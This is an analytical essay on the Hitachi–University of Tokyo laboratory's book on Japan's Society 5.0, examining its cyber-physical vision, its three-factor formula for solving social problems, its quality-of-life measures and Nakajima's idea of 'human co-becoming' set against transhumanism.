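# The Hitachi–University of Tokyo Laboratory's case for a people-centric Society 5.0

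## The book, its authors and the vision that it explains

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for a future society in which sensors, networks and artificial intelligence link the services that people depend on, from electricity and transport to medical care. The government introduced the term in January 2016. In 2018 H-UTokyo Lab, a laboratory founded by the engineering company Hitachi and the University of Tokyo, published a book to explain it. The English edition, *Society 5.0: A People-centric Super-smart Society* (2020), is free to download. The laboratory's engineers, planners, economists and philosophers argue that a society run on shared data can solve collective problems, such as carbon emissions and the cost of an ageing population, while each person continues to live comfortably and as they choose.

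### The government's definition

Every five years the Japanese government adopts a plan for research and technology. It first proposed Society 5.0 in the *Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan* of 22 January 2016. The "5.0" refers to a fifth kind of society, after hunter-gatherer, agrarian, industrial and information society. This fifth society is meant to grow out of a merger of "cyberspace" with "physical space". H-UTokyo Lab adds its own categories to this scheme, including the following.

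| Society | How people produce | How they travel | Ideal of the city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 Hunter-gatherer | Capture and gathering | On foot | Viability |
| 2.0 Agrarian | Manufacture | Ox, horse | Defensiveness |
| 3.0 Industrial | Mechanization | Car, boat, plane | Functionality |
| 4.0 Information | Information technology | Many modes | Profitability |
| 5.0 Super-smart | Merging of cyberspace and physical space | Autonomous driving | Humanity |

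The last column differs in kind from the others. It is a fact that farmers travelled by ox, but "humanity" as the ideal of a city that does not exist yet can only be an intention, and "profitability" is a fairly pointed description of the present.

In 2016 the vision was mostly about industry. The plan has four pillars, and Society 5.0 belongs to the first, on new value for future industry and social transformation. Energy, ageing and natural disasters come under the second, as H-UTokyo Lab notes in a footnote. The government joined the two in a strategy paper of June 2017, which supplied the definition that the book works from: a "human-centered society" that can "balance economic advancement with the resolution of social problems". It is to do so with goods and services that meet people's unspoken needs in fine detail, whatever their age, sex, language or place of residence, so that all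 citizens can lead lives "full of comfort and vitality". So the definition sets three aims at once, namely growth, solved social problems and a good life for everybody. (Later official papers credit the balance between growth and social problems to the 2016 plan itself. The laboratory quotes it from the 2017 strategy.)

The "people-centric" of the book's English title and the "human-centered" of government translations both translate the same Japanese phrase, *ningen chūshin*. In the introduction, Atsushi Deguchi and Osamu Kamimura acknowledge that a reader may wonder whether a human-centred society goes without saying. They say they wrote a primer because the government's papers only briefly outline the thinking behind the term.

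### From one room to a whole city

The mechanism is a loop in which sensors collect data, computers work out a response, and machines or people carry it out, which changes the world and so produces new data. Deguchi and six co-authors introduce it in the first chapter with the example of an air conditioner. The unit measures the room's temperature, and a small computer inside compares it with the temperature the user has chosen and starts or stops the airflow. Even this program contains a model of the room, though a very poor one that reduces the room to a single number, its temperature.

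A better model includes more data. Some air conditioners already sense where people are and adjust the temperature around them, which requires a model that includes the size of the room, the temperature in different parts of it and the positions of the occupants. To predict the effect of a stronger airflow, the model must also reflect the insulation of the walls and the weather outside. Nobody has to enter all of this by hand, because the system tries a setting and measures the result. If the room misses the target, the AI treats the gap as an error in the model and corrects it. After enough rounds, the model behaves like the room. H-UTokyo Lab calls this "merging", meaning that the model and the thing modelled resemble each other so closely that nobody could tell them apart. The government's account is similar. MEXT's *扉絵（Society 5.0）について* (2022), a short explanation from the science ministry,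 describes data flowing from the real world into supercomputers, where AI helps with simulation and prediction, and the results going back into the real world.

Engineers call a loop of this kind a cyber-physical system, and power stations and railways already run on them. The new element would be the reach. A railway's control system models trains and a power company's models electricity, each separately from the other. In Society 5.0 the models would connect, and the loop would take in energy, transport, medical care, shopping, education, work and leisure together. (Germany's Industrie 4.0, with which the chapter compares the Japanese vision, applies the same idea mainly to factories.)

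The book uses traffic congestion to illustrate the benefits of modelling an entire city. A city with jammed roads might decide to build a subway, which is slow and expensive. But people may be driving because the streets are unsafe, or because the water is too filthy for them to want to take the river bus. Poor drainage may flood the roads whenever it rains, or illegally parked cars may block the streets around a market that has no car park. Better policing, sewage treatment or drains, or moving the market, would then be cheaper than a tunnel, but a model of transport alone would miss these remedies. With a model of the entire city, planners could compare them within a fixed budget and look for side effects. Other cities could reuse the method of analysis, even if the results did not apply to them.

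This remains a thought experiment. The chapter names no city where a linked model found the cheaper remedy, and it acknowledges that urban planners already study how one service affects another. Its prediction that AI will spot connections planners would overlook seems plausible, but the chapter offers no test of it.

H-UTokyo Lab also recognises that choosing a target is harder for a city than for an air-conditioned room. A person living alone in a one-room flat can set the temperature freely, but several people sharing the flat must average their preferences, take a vote or let one of them decide. A city has far more residents, with many more wants, and well-being, unlike temperature, is mostly hard to measure. Cooling a room also affects people outside it, because the power often comes from fossil fuels, which warm the planet. But H-UTokyo Lab argues that if everyone gave up such comforts,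 life would be drab and the economy would stall. More data improves the model of the city but does not determine what the target should be. For that decision, the laboratory proposes a separate method, Habitat Innovation, which splits a social target into three factors.

### Data that informs and data that acts

The chapter distinguishes data from information and knowledge. A town's register of residents is data. If someone sorts it by age and year and finds that the population is shrinking, that finding is information. To decide on a response, the town needs knowledge of the likely causes, the experience of other towns, and the general rules that experts have drawn from many cases. Until now, people and computers have worked together to turn data into information and knowledge. The chapter predicts that in Society 5.0 this process will run without human intervention, and that people will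 have better access to the resulting knowledge.

Data can then change the world in two ways. The first is by informing human decisions. Transport planners have traditionally sent out researchers with hand-held counters, but this is costly, so they have figures for only a few places, taken years apart. With phone signals, prepaid travel cards and street cameras, they could track movement across the whole city in real time, and they could add shopping records to learn why people travel. Residents and officials would still argue about what to build, but they could use a live model of the city when they did.

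In the other route, people make no decision at the moment of action. Traffic lights today follow a program that a person wrote, but no person could write one that perfectly weighs congestion, exhaust fumes, waiting pedestrians and railway crossings. People would instead define the best state of traffic, and AI would develop its own program by learning from measured results which pattern of signals comes closest to it.

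Deguchi and his co-authors argue that the two routes will exist side by side, and that the first is not a stage on the way to full automation. Their reason is that only people can decide how much a driver's smooth journey is worth against a pedestrian's wait. They want such questions settled by consultation, with residents as the chief participants, and the consensus then carried out by automated systems. This division of labour would probably be less clear in practice, because someone has to turn the consensus into numbers that an algorithm can pursue. The chapter does not cover who would do this or how residents could check the result.

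H-UTokyo Lab's vision goes somewhat beyond these two routes. Earlier in the chapter, the lab writes that the information produced by the loop will "directly shape our actions and behavior", as well as the running of generators and railways. It warns that if every service is driven by data, people may lose their agency and passively follow whatever the AI recommends, which it says does not sound like a very interesting life. To prevent this, the lab proposes teaching people to use data. It points to Barcelona, where citizens developed sensor boards for their balconies to record noise and air pollution and can cite the published readings when they campaign for better environmental policy. By contrast, the lab finds that few people in Japan think of data as something they could use themselves.

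### Who wrote the book, and what they had at stake

Hitachi and the university founded the laboratory in June 2016, five months after the government published its plan. The book's Japanese edition came out on 26 October 2018. The English translation lists 21 contributors: 12 from the University of Tokyo, eight from Hitachi and one from Japan's Building Research Institute. Two Hitachi researchers, Hideyuki Matsuoka and Chiaki Hirai, wrote the chapter on Habitat Innovation. Other chapters cover smart cities, urban data and engineering projects.

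The leading author is Atsushi Deguchi, an urban planner at the University of Tokyo, who wrote or co-wrote five of the seven non-interview chapters. He is easy to confuse with Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University whose work on the self covers related topics but who did not contribute to the book.

The book's philosophers, Shinji Kajitani and Takahiro Nakajima, co-wrote the sixth chapter, on a "nonmonetary society", with Atsushi Deguchi and the economists Hiroshi Ohashi and Tsutomu Watanabe. That chapter contains the book's discussion of wealth after capitalism and of "human co-becoming", the idea that people become human together with others. The contents page credits the chapter to all five jointly, so neither discussion can safely be attributed to one of them.

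Kaori Karasawa, a social psychologist who wrote the final chapter with Deguchi, is less enthusiastic about the project than the engineers. In a summary for the University of Tokyo's *Society 5.0 A People-centric Super-smart Society* (2020), she writes that neither a society devoted only to convenience and efficiency nor one in which big data and AI control people would be truly human-centred. She adds that technology does not benefit everyone equally and that people who get more comfort may simply want more. Upgrading society "from a level 4.0 to a level 5.0" does not by itself give everyone an equal chance of happiness.

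The sponsors were involved in making the policy. The seventh chapter is a conversation between Hiroaki Nakanishi, then chairman of Hitachi, and Makoto Gonokami, then president of the university. Nakanishi recalls that both helped to draft the Fifth Plan as members of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Gonokami adds that they went on to develop the idea in a second government council, and he gives Nakanishi much of the credit for popularizing the term. Hitachi also promoted the idea in its own journal, with a 2017 interview about how the plan came about.

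Hitachi sells the energy, rail and information systems that anyone building a Society 5.0 would need. Nakanishi himself draws a parallel between the national slogan and the "social innovation business" he had introduced at the company, where many colleagues were at first unsure what the phrase meant. He also says that the laboratory's energy research is not meant to benefit Hitachi alone. The book is still advocacy by interested parties. That doesn't make its arguments wrong, but the claim most useful to a seller of large systems, that linking services across a whole city achieves more than running each of them well, needs independent evidence.

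### The definition after the book

While the government was preparing the next plan, a panel paper, the Cabinet Office's *目指すべき Society 5.0 の姿* ("The Society 5.0 to aim for"), conceded that ordinary citizens found Society 5.0 hard to picture and that few could say from experience how it differed from Society 4.0.

The Sixth Plan, which covered 2021 to 2025, kept the name and the merging of cyberspace with physical space but described the goal differently. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan* presents Society 5.0 as a sustainable and resilient society that keeps people safe and lets each individual realize "diverse happiness". The pandemic and the climate crisis are prominent in the reasoning. In a Japanese summary, the Cabinet Office's *第６期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画（要旨）*, the planners express sympathy with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals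 and add "trust" and "sharing", which they call values distinctive of Japan.

The current plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026, barely uses the term "Society 5.0". The Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026) states that the country's goal was set with the earlier Society 5.0 "in mind" and reflects the changes of the past five years. Its new definition of the society to aim for omits the name, the merging of cyberspace and physical space, and the phrase "human-centred". It describes a prosperous and secure society in which growth and innovation feed each other and national security is assured, and in which each person can pursue her own form of well-being. The official overview, the Cabinet Office's *第７期「科学技術・イノベーション基本計画」のポイント*, does not mention Society 5.0. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026), Prime Minister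 Sanae Takaichi described the plan as a strategy to make science, technology and innovation "a growth driver".

The aims have mostly survived, but the relation between them has changed. In 2017 the government wanted to balance growth against solving social problems, as two goods that might conflict. In the 2026 plan, sustained growth comes first and provides the strength to solve those problems. The book takes the earlier view, and its central method is an attempt to show how the balance could work.

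## A formula for solving social problems without sacrifice

H-UTokyo Lab presents Society 5.0 as more than a programme for efficiency and compares it mainly with Industrie 4.0, which the German government announced in November 2011. In April 2013, a working group under Henning Kagermann, a former chairman of the software company SAP, set out the details of Industrie 4.0. The group wanted "smart factories" that run a cyber-physical loop over every stage of production. The software could also pay for parts, detect and correct faults, and adapt products to individual customers.

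Deguchi and his co-authors acknowledge that the two programmes have a lot in common. Both rely on connected sensors, AI and big data, and in both the state leads and brings in companies and universities. But Germany applied the technology to manufacturing, where success can be measured fairly easily by lower costs. Japan wants to apply it to all of society and judge the result by citizens' quality of life, which is much harder to measure.

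The chapter goes too far when it adds that Industrie 4.0 "says nothing" about the effects on the public. The German working group also promised employees more flexible hours and a better balance between work and private life. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an "Industry 5.0" that is human-centric, sustainable and resilient, with technology that adapts to the worker. Its values are similar to those of Society 5.0, but its scope is narrower. The Commission starts from industry and its workers, whereas Society 5.0 also covers patients, commuters and people at home. Society 5.0 is still distinctive in promising to solve society's problems without lowering anybody's quality of life, and the book offers a formula for doing so.

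### Splitting a target into three factors

In the Habitat Innovation chapter, Hitachi researchers Matsuoka and Hirai warn that numerical targets can lead to bad policy. If a government looks only at carbon emissions per person, the obvious policy is to make people do less. They reject this because a society of enforced frugality would not be people-centric. Instead, they break the target into parts and ask which ones can be reduced without hurting anyone.

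Emissions per person equal the emissions from each unit of energy multiplied by the energy that each person uses. With clean enough energy, nobody would have to use less of it. But Japan cannot switch entirely to renewables in the short term, so energy use has to fall as well, and here they make their main move. The energy that people consume and the benefit they get from it are partly independent. An air conditioner that stops when the room empties saves power at no cost in comfort, and an LED bulb gives the same light for less electricity. So they insert a further quantity, "activity", meaning roughly what people get to do:

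emissions/person = (emissions/energy) × (energy/activity) × (activity/person)

The laboratory calls the first factor structural transformation, which needs government leadership because it means rebuilding the energy supply. The second factor is technological innovation. The third represents quality of life, which must stay level or rise, so all of the reduction has to come from the first two.

When the book appeared, Japan was aiming to cut its emissions by 80% by 2050. Suppose, for example, that emissions per person must fall by the same 80% while activity per person rises by 20%. Carbon per unit of energy multiplied by energy per activity must then fall to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or one sixth, of its present value. If both factors fall by the same proportion, each must drop by about 59%. If carbon per unit of energy only halves, energy per activity must drop by two thirds.

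With no rise in activity, the equal cuts would still be 55% each. A 20% gain in activity adds only about four percentage points to each cut, so the approach is attractive because people can do somewhat more without making the 80% target much harder to reach. In October 2020 the government raised the target to net zero by 2050. Energy per activity can shrink but can't reach zero, so the energy supply now has to become carbon-free, except for emissions offset by removing carbon from the air. Efficiency mainly determines how large and expensive that supply must be.

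### The same method for work and infrastructure

Japan's working-age population was 76 million in 2015, and the forecast that Matsuoka and Hirai cite has it falling to 52 million by 2050. For this problem the target is a quantity to raise:

value/person = (value/working hours) × (working hours/free hours) × (free hours/person)

Here, quality of life means free time. If workers produce 25% more value per hour, they can work 20% fewer hours and produce as much as before, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Someone with 40 working hours and 40 free hours a week could then work 32 hours and have 48 free, a 20% increase in free time. The formula counts only active work, not "waiting hours" such as commuting and waiting for materials. A worker who avoids these by working from home gains free time even if her productivity does not change.

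The forecast decline in the working-age population to 52 million makes the task larger. To keep total output at its 2015 level, each person of working age must produce about 46% more than in 2015. If they are also to work 20% fewer hours, the value they produce per hour must rise by about 83%, or 1.7% a year for 35 years, which is demanding but not absurd.

Infrastructure is the chapter's third case. Japan built most of its roads, bridges and waterworks between the 1950s and the 1970s, and renewing them would cost an estimated 190 trillion yen over the fifty years to 2060. Fewer people will be left to pay for this, and they will still live spread over the same area. Matsuoka and Hirai split the maintenance cost per person into three factors: the cost of moving a given volume of people and goods, the volume that must move to provide a service, and the services each person receives. Compact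 towns would lower the cost of movement, and remote medicine and teaching would reduce how much movement each service requires.

The laboratory rejects forced relocation to the compact towns because it would take away people's choice. Instead, towns should be attractive enough that residents want to move in, and the infrastructure outside them should shrink as people leave. But some people will stay, and they may lose their railway or their school. The formula was meant to rule out such sacrifices, but because it uses averages, it can't show whether these residents get fewer services while services per person rise overall.

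*Subject of Research* gives the general version of the laboratory's formula. The social cost per person equals the cost per resource used, times the resources used per benefit, times the benefits per person. The formula applies to any problem that can be broken down this way.

### What the formula leaves open

The climate version closely resembles the Kaya identity, which the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya devised around 1990 and which climate scientists use widely. Per person, it reads:

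emissions/person = (emissions/energy) × (energy/GDP) × (GDP/person)

The book's formula differs from Kaya's only in using activity instead of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces. This matters because GDP is a poor guide to how well people live (the book also discusses wealth that GDP misses). But unlike GDP, which statisticians publish every quarter, activity has no published figures.

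Both formulas are true by definition, because energy and activity each appear once above the line and once below it, and so cancel. The equation would hold whether a country cut its emissions painlessly or by rationing heat. It shows how far the factors must fall but gives no reason to think that they can. Evidence for that has to come from actual technology. The book's best measured case is a trial that Japanese and American partners ran on the Hawaiian island of Maui from 2011 to 2016. They connected 80 electric cars to the grid so that the batteries could absorb surplus wind power and return it at peak times. According to Deguchi, between 14% and 31% of the cars fed useful power back when demand was highest. This is decent evidence that one obstacle to renewables is manageable on a small island, but it falls far short of showing that Japan could achieve a 59% cut.

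A more serious problem is that Matsuoka and Hirai decline to quantify activity, which they call "in large part conceptual". Activity appears in two of the three factors, so neither of them can be measured separately. The product of those two factors can be measured, since it is energy per person. But if energy per person falls by 10% one winter, households may have insulated their walls, or they may have sat in the cold. The method is meant to distinguish these cases, but it cannot do so without a measure of activity.

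The factors may also affect each other. When a service needs less energy, it gets cheaper and people tend to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. In the example above, suppose that cheaper lighting, heating and travel lead people to increase their activity by 50% instead of 20%. Emissions per person then fall by 75% and miss the target. In the formula, this rebound would count as a gain in quality of life. The formula doesn't show when more activity stops being worth the emissions, and a society that must also meet its climate target has to decide that.

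Matsuoka and Hirai partly answer this by writing that the "main point" of the formula is to prompt a discussion of how to define quality of life. It does this quite well. An official who has to fill in the third factor can't quietly count a colder home as progress, and will probably look harder for options that don't make people's lives worse. But the book also uses the formula as evidence that Japan can solve its problems without sacrifice, which a prompt for discussion can't provide.

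The climate formula raises the suspicion that Society 5.0 is efficiency under another name. Two of the formula's three factors measure efficiency, and nearly all the remedies in the chapter aim to improve it, such as buses that run when passengers want them, couriers who know whether anyone is at home, and buildings that avoid peaks in power use. A German smart factory would pursue much the same kind of savings. The third factor would set Society 5.0 apart, but the 2020 book gives it no content.

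### Do residents lead?

Matsuoka and Hirai also claim that their approach differs in who does the innovating. Until now, governments have led structural change and companies have led technical change. They argue that data could make residents the "chief actors of innovation", and say they chose the name Habitat Innovation with this in mind. They also warn that some residents might use data for their own ends, and that officials might hesitate to give the lead to a public that thinks only of the short term.

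Barcelona, where citizens have sensors on their balconies, is the model. In most of the other examples from the city, the authorities run the services and residents mostly benefit as customers. Deguchi describes sensors at road junctions that measure fumes and noise. When the readings are high, the traffic lights change so that vehicles pass without stopping. Sensors in the asphalt show drivers where they can park, and waste containers signal when they are full. The city does publish sensor readings through an open platform called Sentilo, so anyone may use them. Deguchi writes that fumes and noise have fallen but gives no measurements.

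Japan's smart cities grew out of energy trials that the government began in 2010 in Yokohama, Toyota, Kitakyushu and Keihanna Science City, and Deguchi calls the resulting model "technology-led". At Kashiwa-no-ha, a new town near Tokyo that the book treats as a leading example, Hitachi developed the system that manages the energy supply. Deguchi wants citizens to lead in future, or at least to take part. This was still a hope in 2018, and the laboratory's later work gives some idea of what came of it.

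### The sequel and its trials

H-UTokyo Lab's *The Architecture of "Society 5.0"* is a handbook for people who build smart cities. The laboratory published it in Japanese in December 2023 and in English in April 2025. In the prologue, Deguchi admits that Society 5.0 had remained a vision without a method, and that the benefits of digital technology were reaching only certain regions, social groups and industries. The book proposes six "key factors" to address these problems: social acceptance, data governance, citizen participation, assessment based on quality of life, staff training, and a "data ecosystem" in which organisations can share and use data.

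To involve citizens, the laboratory ran a "living lab" at Kashiwa-no-ha, where residents and developers work on services together. One programme recruited people aged 70 or over through a community health centre to help design an AI service against frailty. In another, on AI cameras in public places, residents listed the risks and someone suggested a function for dog owners, so the organisers surveyed dog owners in the area. Residents clearly had some influence on these services. But in H-UTokyo Lab's diagram of an ideal programme, the "program owner", such as a company or a university, makes the decisions, while ordinary citizens contribute ideas and answer surveys. Such consultation can be valuable, but it falls well short of making residents the chief actors.

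The social acceptance factor has a similar slant. In *smartcity six key factors*, the laboratory defines it as a state in which the public is well informed, takes part in decisions and consents to the project. By this definition, social acceptance would fall short if residents studied a project carefully and rejected it. The laboratory also tried to widen public discussion of urban planning with data displays about a street in Matsuyama and workshops on Zoom. Its table of contents lists one "unsuccessful attempt", an online dialogue that people could join at different times.

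The most interesting work is on the empty third factor. Kei Suzuki, Mitsuharu Tai and Tomoyo Sasao propose a measure called ActiveQoL, which asks how satisfied people are with everyday activities such as sleep, work, meals and exercise. They assume satisfaction depends on whether a person likes the activity, spends the right amount of time on it, has conditions that suit her and has the company she wants. A messaging app sends her five short questions at intervals during the day, and she rates her satisfaction from 1 to 5. Eventually, wearable sensors would recognise the activity so that she has less to fill in.

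To judge a city, officials would look for people who like an activity but are unhappy with it or don't do it at all. If many residents enjoy exercise but few are satisfied with their opportunities for it, the city has a problem it can work on. A new park succeeds if it makes some of them satisfied. People who dislike exercise don't count against the city. This is a better test than counting hospitals and parks, which is how Japanese ministries have tended to assess smart cities, and it would be quicker than the long questionnaires that some local governments use. Suzuki and his colleagues warn that an evaluator could cheat by choosing a group that is already content.

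The team tested the measure in Kakogawa, a city in Hyogo Prefecture, on a seminar that taught older people to use smartphones. Participants filled in a paper survey beforehand, since they couldn't yet use the app, and answered on their phones afterwards. The chapter doesn't report whether satisfaction changed, because the team had not yet analysed the data. It describes the tool as "still in the testing stage" and reports that answering the questions remains stressful.

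Even a finished ActiveQoL would not complete the formula. Energy per activity only makes sense if activity is an amount that can double. A satisfaction score is a ranking with a ceiling, so a 4 can't be read as twice the satisfaction of a 2, and a 4.5 can't rise by 20% without passing the ceiling. The laboratory could pursue a workable version of its promise without the formula by cutting emissions and energy use while separately checking that satisfaction doesn't fall.

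## Human co-becoming and the contrast with transhumanism

The philosophers who contributed to the 2020 book consider satisfaction alone a poor guide to quality of life. Someone who enjoys spending every day at home watching television would score well on ActiveQoL. The book's sixth chapter presents almost the same case as a life that needs to change, because such a person rarely talks to anyone and can do very little. The chapter starts with wealth that money doesn't measure and ends with a new definition of the human being. That definition can be compared with transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic limits of the human body and mind.

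### Wealth without a price

Economists distinguish a thing's exchange value, which is its market price, from its use value, which is the good it does its users. H-UTokyo Lab argues that GDP measures only exchange value. When more people fall ill, medicine sales rise and so does GDP, although nobody's life is better for it. Friendship, trust and peace of mind have no price, and neither do many online services that people would hate to lose.

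The University of Tokyo's Watanabe Lab tried to estimate the value of one of these services by asking users of Line, a free messaging app, how much money they would want to give it up. The average answer was 4.07 million yen a year. For 70 million users, that comes to about 285 trillion yen, or roughly half of Japan's GDP at the time, which is hard to believe for a messaging app. But respondents had to assume that their contacts would keep using Line, so they were probably valuing contact with friends and family more than the software itself.

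The laboratory takes its account of where the economy is heading from the American writer Jeremy Rifkin. Companies compete by reducing the cost of producing one more unit. That cost is already close to zero for an e-book or an online course, and Rifkin expects small-scale renewables and 3D printing to bring it close to zero for energy and manufactured goods. Prices and profits would then vanish, and people would share what they used to buy. In this "Collaborative Commons", a person could be rich without owning much, because wealth would depend on how much people share.

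The same chapter's discussion of digital platforms gives good reasons for doubt. A platform is expensive to build even if each extra user costs nothing, and users tend to gather on the biggest one until few competitors remain. Uber and Airbnb, which the laboratory cites as examples of sharing, charge for rides and rooms. The laboratory worries more about politics, because somebody has to manage the sharing and those in power could use that to justify "surveillance and control". It leaves open how technology might prevent this.

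### From things to people

Takahiro Nakajima, a specialist in Chinese and comparative philosophy, almost certainly wrote the part on human co-becoming. In November 2019 he published the same argument under his own name, with many of the same examples, in *Human Co-becoming*, an essay for Hitachi's journal.

Nakajima starts from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote in 1966 that "man is an invention of recent date" and might soon disappear. Foucault meant the modern idea of the human being as the foundation of knowledge, not the human species. He thought this idea had formed around the end of the eighteenth century. Nakajima connects it with capitalism. He argues that economists before Adam Smith treated wealth purely as a matter of exchange. Smith traced it to labour in 1776, and human beings came to see themselves above all as workers. Nakajima calls this stage "capitalism based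 upon things".

In the twentieth century, capitalism turned to "events", meaning information and experiences. Producers made goods that differed slightly, and advertisers created demand for the differences. People now counted mainly as consumers. Nakajima adds that they also became "consumable differences" themselves. He doesn't explain the phrase, but a company that sells data about its users' tastes to advertisers would be an obvious example.

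He thinks workers and consumers have ownership in common. In his view, people own holidays much as they own refrigerators, and having more of either does not change them. So he proposes a further stage, "human capitalism", in which value lies in people's transformation and investment goes into helping them change. He imagines a future in which technology "far exceeds human abilities" and has freed people from labour and consumption, or deprived them of both. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and Yasuo Deguchi, the Kyoto philosopher, writes in his slides for *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The proper relationship between humans and AI") that AI is coming to surpass people intellectually and is entering every field of research.

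The book's history is loose. Foucault bet that "man" would vanish if the foundations of modern thought crumbled, and the book turns this conditional bet into a prediction about the twentieth century. Foucault also credited the decisive break in economics to David Ricardo rather than Smith. But the proposal can still hold without the history. A person can own a piano for years without being able to play it. If she learns, she hears music differently, and she can't sell or give that change to anyone else.

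The word "capitalism" is harder to defend. Economists already use "human capital" to mean the skills that people acquire at some cost and that later raise their earnings. Nakajima wants the return on investment to be a changed person rather than a higher income, but he doesn't explain who would provide the money or what they would get back. As it stands, human capitalism is closer to an argument for public spending on education and community life than to a new form of capitalism.

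### Becoming human with others

Nakajima takes the phrase "human becoming" from Roger Ames, a scholar of Confucian philosophy. For Ames, a person consists of the roles she lives out, such as daughter, teacher or neighbour, with no separate self behind them that was complete from the start. Nakajima adds the "co-" because nobody becomes human alone. A child learns to speak only because others speak to it, and in his view the rest of becoming human works the same way.

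Nakajima first cites the Zen master Dōgen, who in about 1234 described two ways of studying Buddhism. The student listens to a master, which changes the mind, and sits in meditation, which changes the body. It matters to Nakajima that the student needs a teacher even in Zen, which people often regard as a religion of self-reliance. He takes from Dōgen the idea that people should shrink their egos to make room for others.

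Amartya Sen's concept of capability, a person's actual ability to do what she values doing, makes this a guide to spending. Teaching a village without water to dig a well increases its capability more than giving it a drinks machine. Nakajima compares giving the isolated television viewer some DVDs with teaching her to ride a bicycle. The DVDs would make her evenings more pleasant, but the lessons would bring her together with a teacher and then get her out of the house.

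Nakajima would like official indexes of capability and of social mobility, though he doesn't say how to construct them. His historical example of mobility is weak. The examinations that the Japanese government introduced around 1790 on a Chinese model were mainly for the shogun's retainers, so they can hardly have opened society to everyone else.

The last element is "engaged knowing", which Nakajima finds in Kūkai, a ninth-century Buddhist monk, through the work of the American philosopher Thomas Kasulis. A geologist knows about clay, while a potter knows clay from working with it. Similarly, knowing a person requires some shared life with her, not just reading her file. Nakajima imagines engineers building a robot that teaches Kūkai's doctrine, and he objects that its pupils would still be spectators.

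This principle is awkward for a book about smart cities, because a computer model of a city that tracks residents through their phones and travel cards gives the geologist's kind of knowledge about them, and more sensors would not change that. Nakajima never applies his distinction to the cyber-physical system, but in the 2019 essay he does criticise the aim of comfort, which is part of the government's definition of Society 5.0. He writes that uniform comfort can get in the way of free thinking and doesn't necessarily increase what people can do. He wants engineers to create situations in which people take an active part and change.

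### What transhumanists want

The word "transhumanism" does not appear in the book's introduction or in its chapters on the vision, the formula, nonmonetary society and the outlook, so the contrast is an inference from the text. Nakajima comes close to the subject when he wrongly claims that twentieth-century visions of the future lacked the possibility of fundamental human change. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing most of their bodies with machinery, and in 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley used "transhumanism" as the name for humanity transcending itself.

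The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the modern position clearly in *Transhumanist Values*, an essay from the early 2000s. He describes human nature as unfinished and lists limits he would like people to be able to overcome, including short lives, weak intellects, fragile bodies, narrow senses and poor control over mood. The core value is the opportunity to explore ways of living that these limits now rule out. He wants everyone to have this opportunity, with safeguards against technologies that could destroy humanity. In his abstract for *In defense of posthuman dignity* (2005), Bostrom adds that individuals should have broad discretion over which enhancements they use. He also lists Rifkin among the writers who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature, though the laboratory cites Rifkin only for his economics.

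Bostrom and Nakajima both think that people are unfinished and that changing them is worth more than giving them more possessions. They disagree less about means than they seem to. Bostrom accepts education and cultural refinement as ways of improving people and wants to add medicine and technology. Nakajima welcomes technology that helps people take part and change. The family of an old man who is losing his memory could reasonably want him to have both a better drug and visitors he can learn something with.

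They are further apart on who changes. The limits on Bostrom's list are limits of one person, and technology could in principle remove them for someone living alone on an island. On Nakajima's view, that person would gain very little from a perfect memory and a thousand years of life. The two sides also differ on the body. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg defends "morphological freedom", a right to modify oneself that he treats as an extension of the right to one's own body. Nakajima writes that people "inhabit (not own!)" their bodies. He doesn't develop the remark, but it would remove one of the usual grounds for leaving enhancement to individual choice.

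### Which transformations are bad?

Nakajima admits that people can transform themselves in any direction, "including undesirable one", and that co-becoming has no fixed goal. This is a serious gap if people's transformation is to be the main value in an economy.

The sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is a hard case for Nakajima. Its followers took instruction from a master, trained their bodies through yoga and meditation, and tried to give up their egos, and together they changed profoundly. The two paths he takes from Dōgen would not distinguish this from a good education.

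He partly answers this elsewhere. In *Revisiting Ethics and Relationships with Others*, a January 2020 essay in Hitachi Review, he writes that ethics is all about "being nice to others". That rules out gassing commuters, but members of a closed group can be very kind to each other while the group ruins their lives. He also remarks that co-becoming is richer when people embrace different languages and worldviews. This helps more, because a sect cuts its members off from both.

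Sen's concept of capability probably helps most. A transformation that prevents a person from leaving the group or changing again later reduces what she can do, even if she says she is happy. Nakajima wants an index of capability that is "open to new chances", which is close to this idea. But this standard is based on the individual and what she values, so it has to come from outside the philosophy of relations.

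Transhumanists have their own version of the problem. Bostrom's test, which he adapts from the philosopher David Lewis, is roughly whether a person would want to want something if she were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. This lets him say that some changes are bad. But nobody alive is fully acquainted with a posthuman life, and becoming posthuman might alter the values by which a person would judge it. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman is that it would be better than being human, and he finds Bostrom's case for that premise badly deficient. Nakajima also needs a reason to think that people will be better for having changed, and he has said less about it than Bostrom. Transhumanists at least start with a rule that nobody should have to change against her will. Co-becoming needs such a rule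 too, particularly in a society where the authorities hold a great deal of data about everyone.

### Being in the West, becoming in the East

The book contrasts human becoming with a "Western traditional idea" of the human as being or having, but many Western philosophers don't fit that description. Heraclitus thought everything was in flux, and in *Process and Reality* (1929) Alfred North Whitehead treated events, not lasting substances, as the basic units of the world. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead argued that a self arises only through interaction with other people, which is nearly Nakajima's thesis. Ames himself has used the pragmatist John Dewey's ideas to interpret Confucius. Transhumanism is also a philosophy of becoming, and Bostrom traces it back to Pico della Mirandola, who wrote in 1486 that human beings have no fixed nature and must shape themselves.

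Nakajima's own sources are just as mixed. He uses Kasulis's interpretation of Kūkai and takes his test of a good investment from Sen, an Indian economist who draws on Aristotle and Smith.

Scholars of Japan have long debated contrasts of this kind. In *The Myth of Japanese Uniqueness* (1986), Peter Dale attacked a popular literature that set a harmonious, intuitive Japan against an individualistic, logical West, arguing that it caricatured both. Nakajima avoids the worst of this by stressing that Dōgen and Kūkai both learned from China and that there are countless other examples around the world. But his argument still relies on "the West" to stand for the isolated self, so it keeps the caricature of the West.

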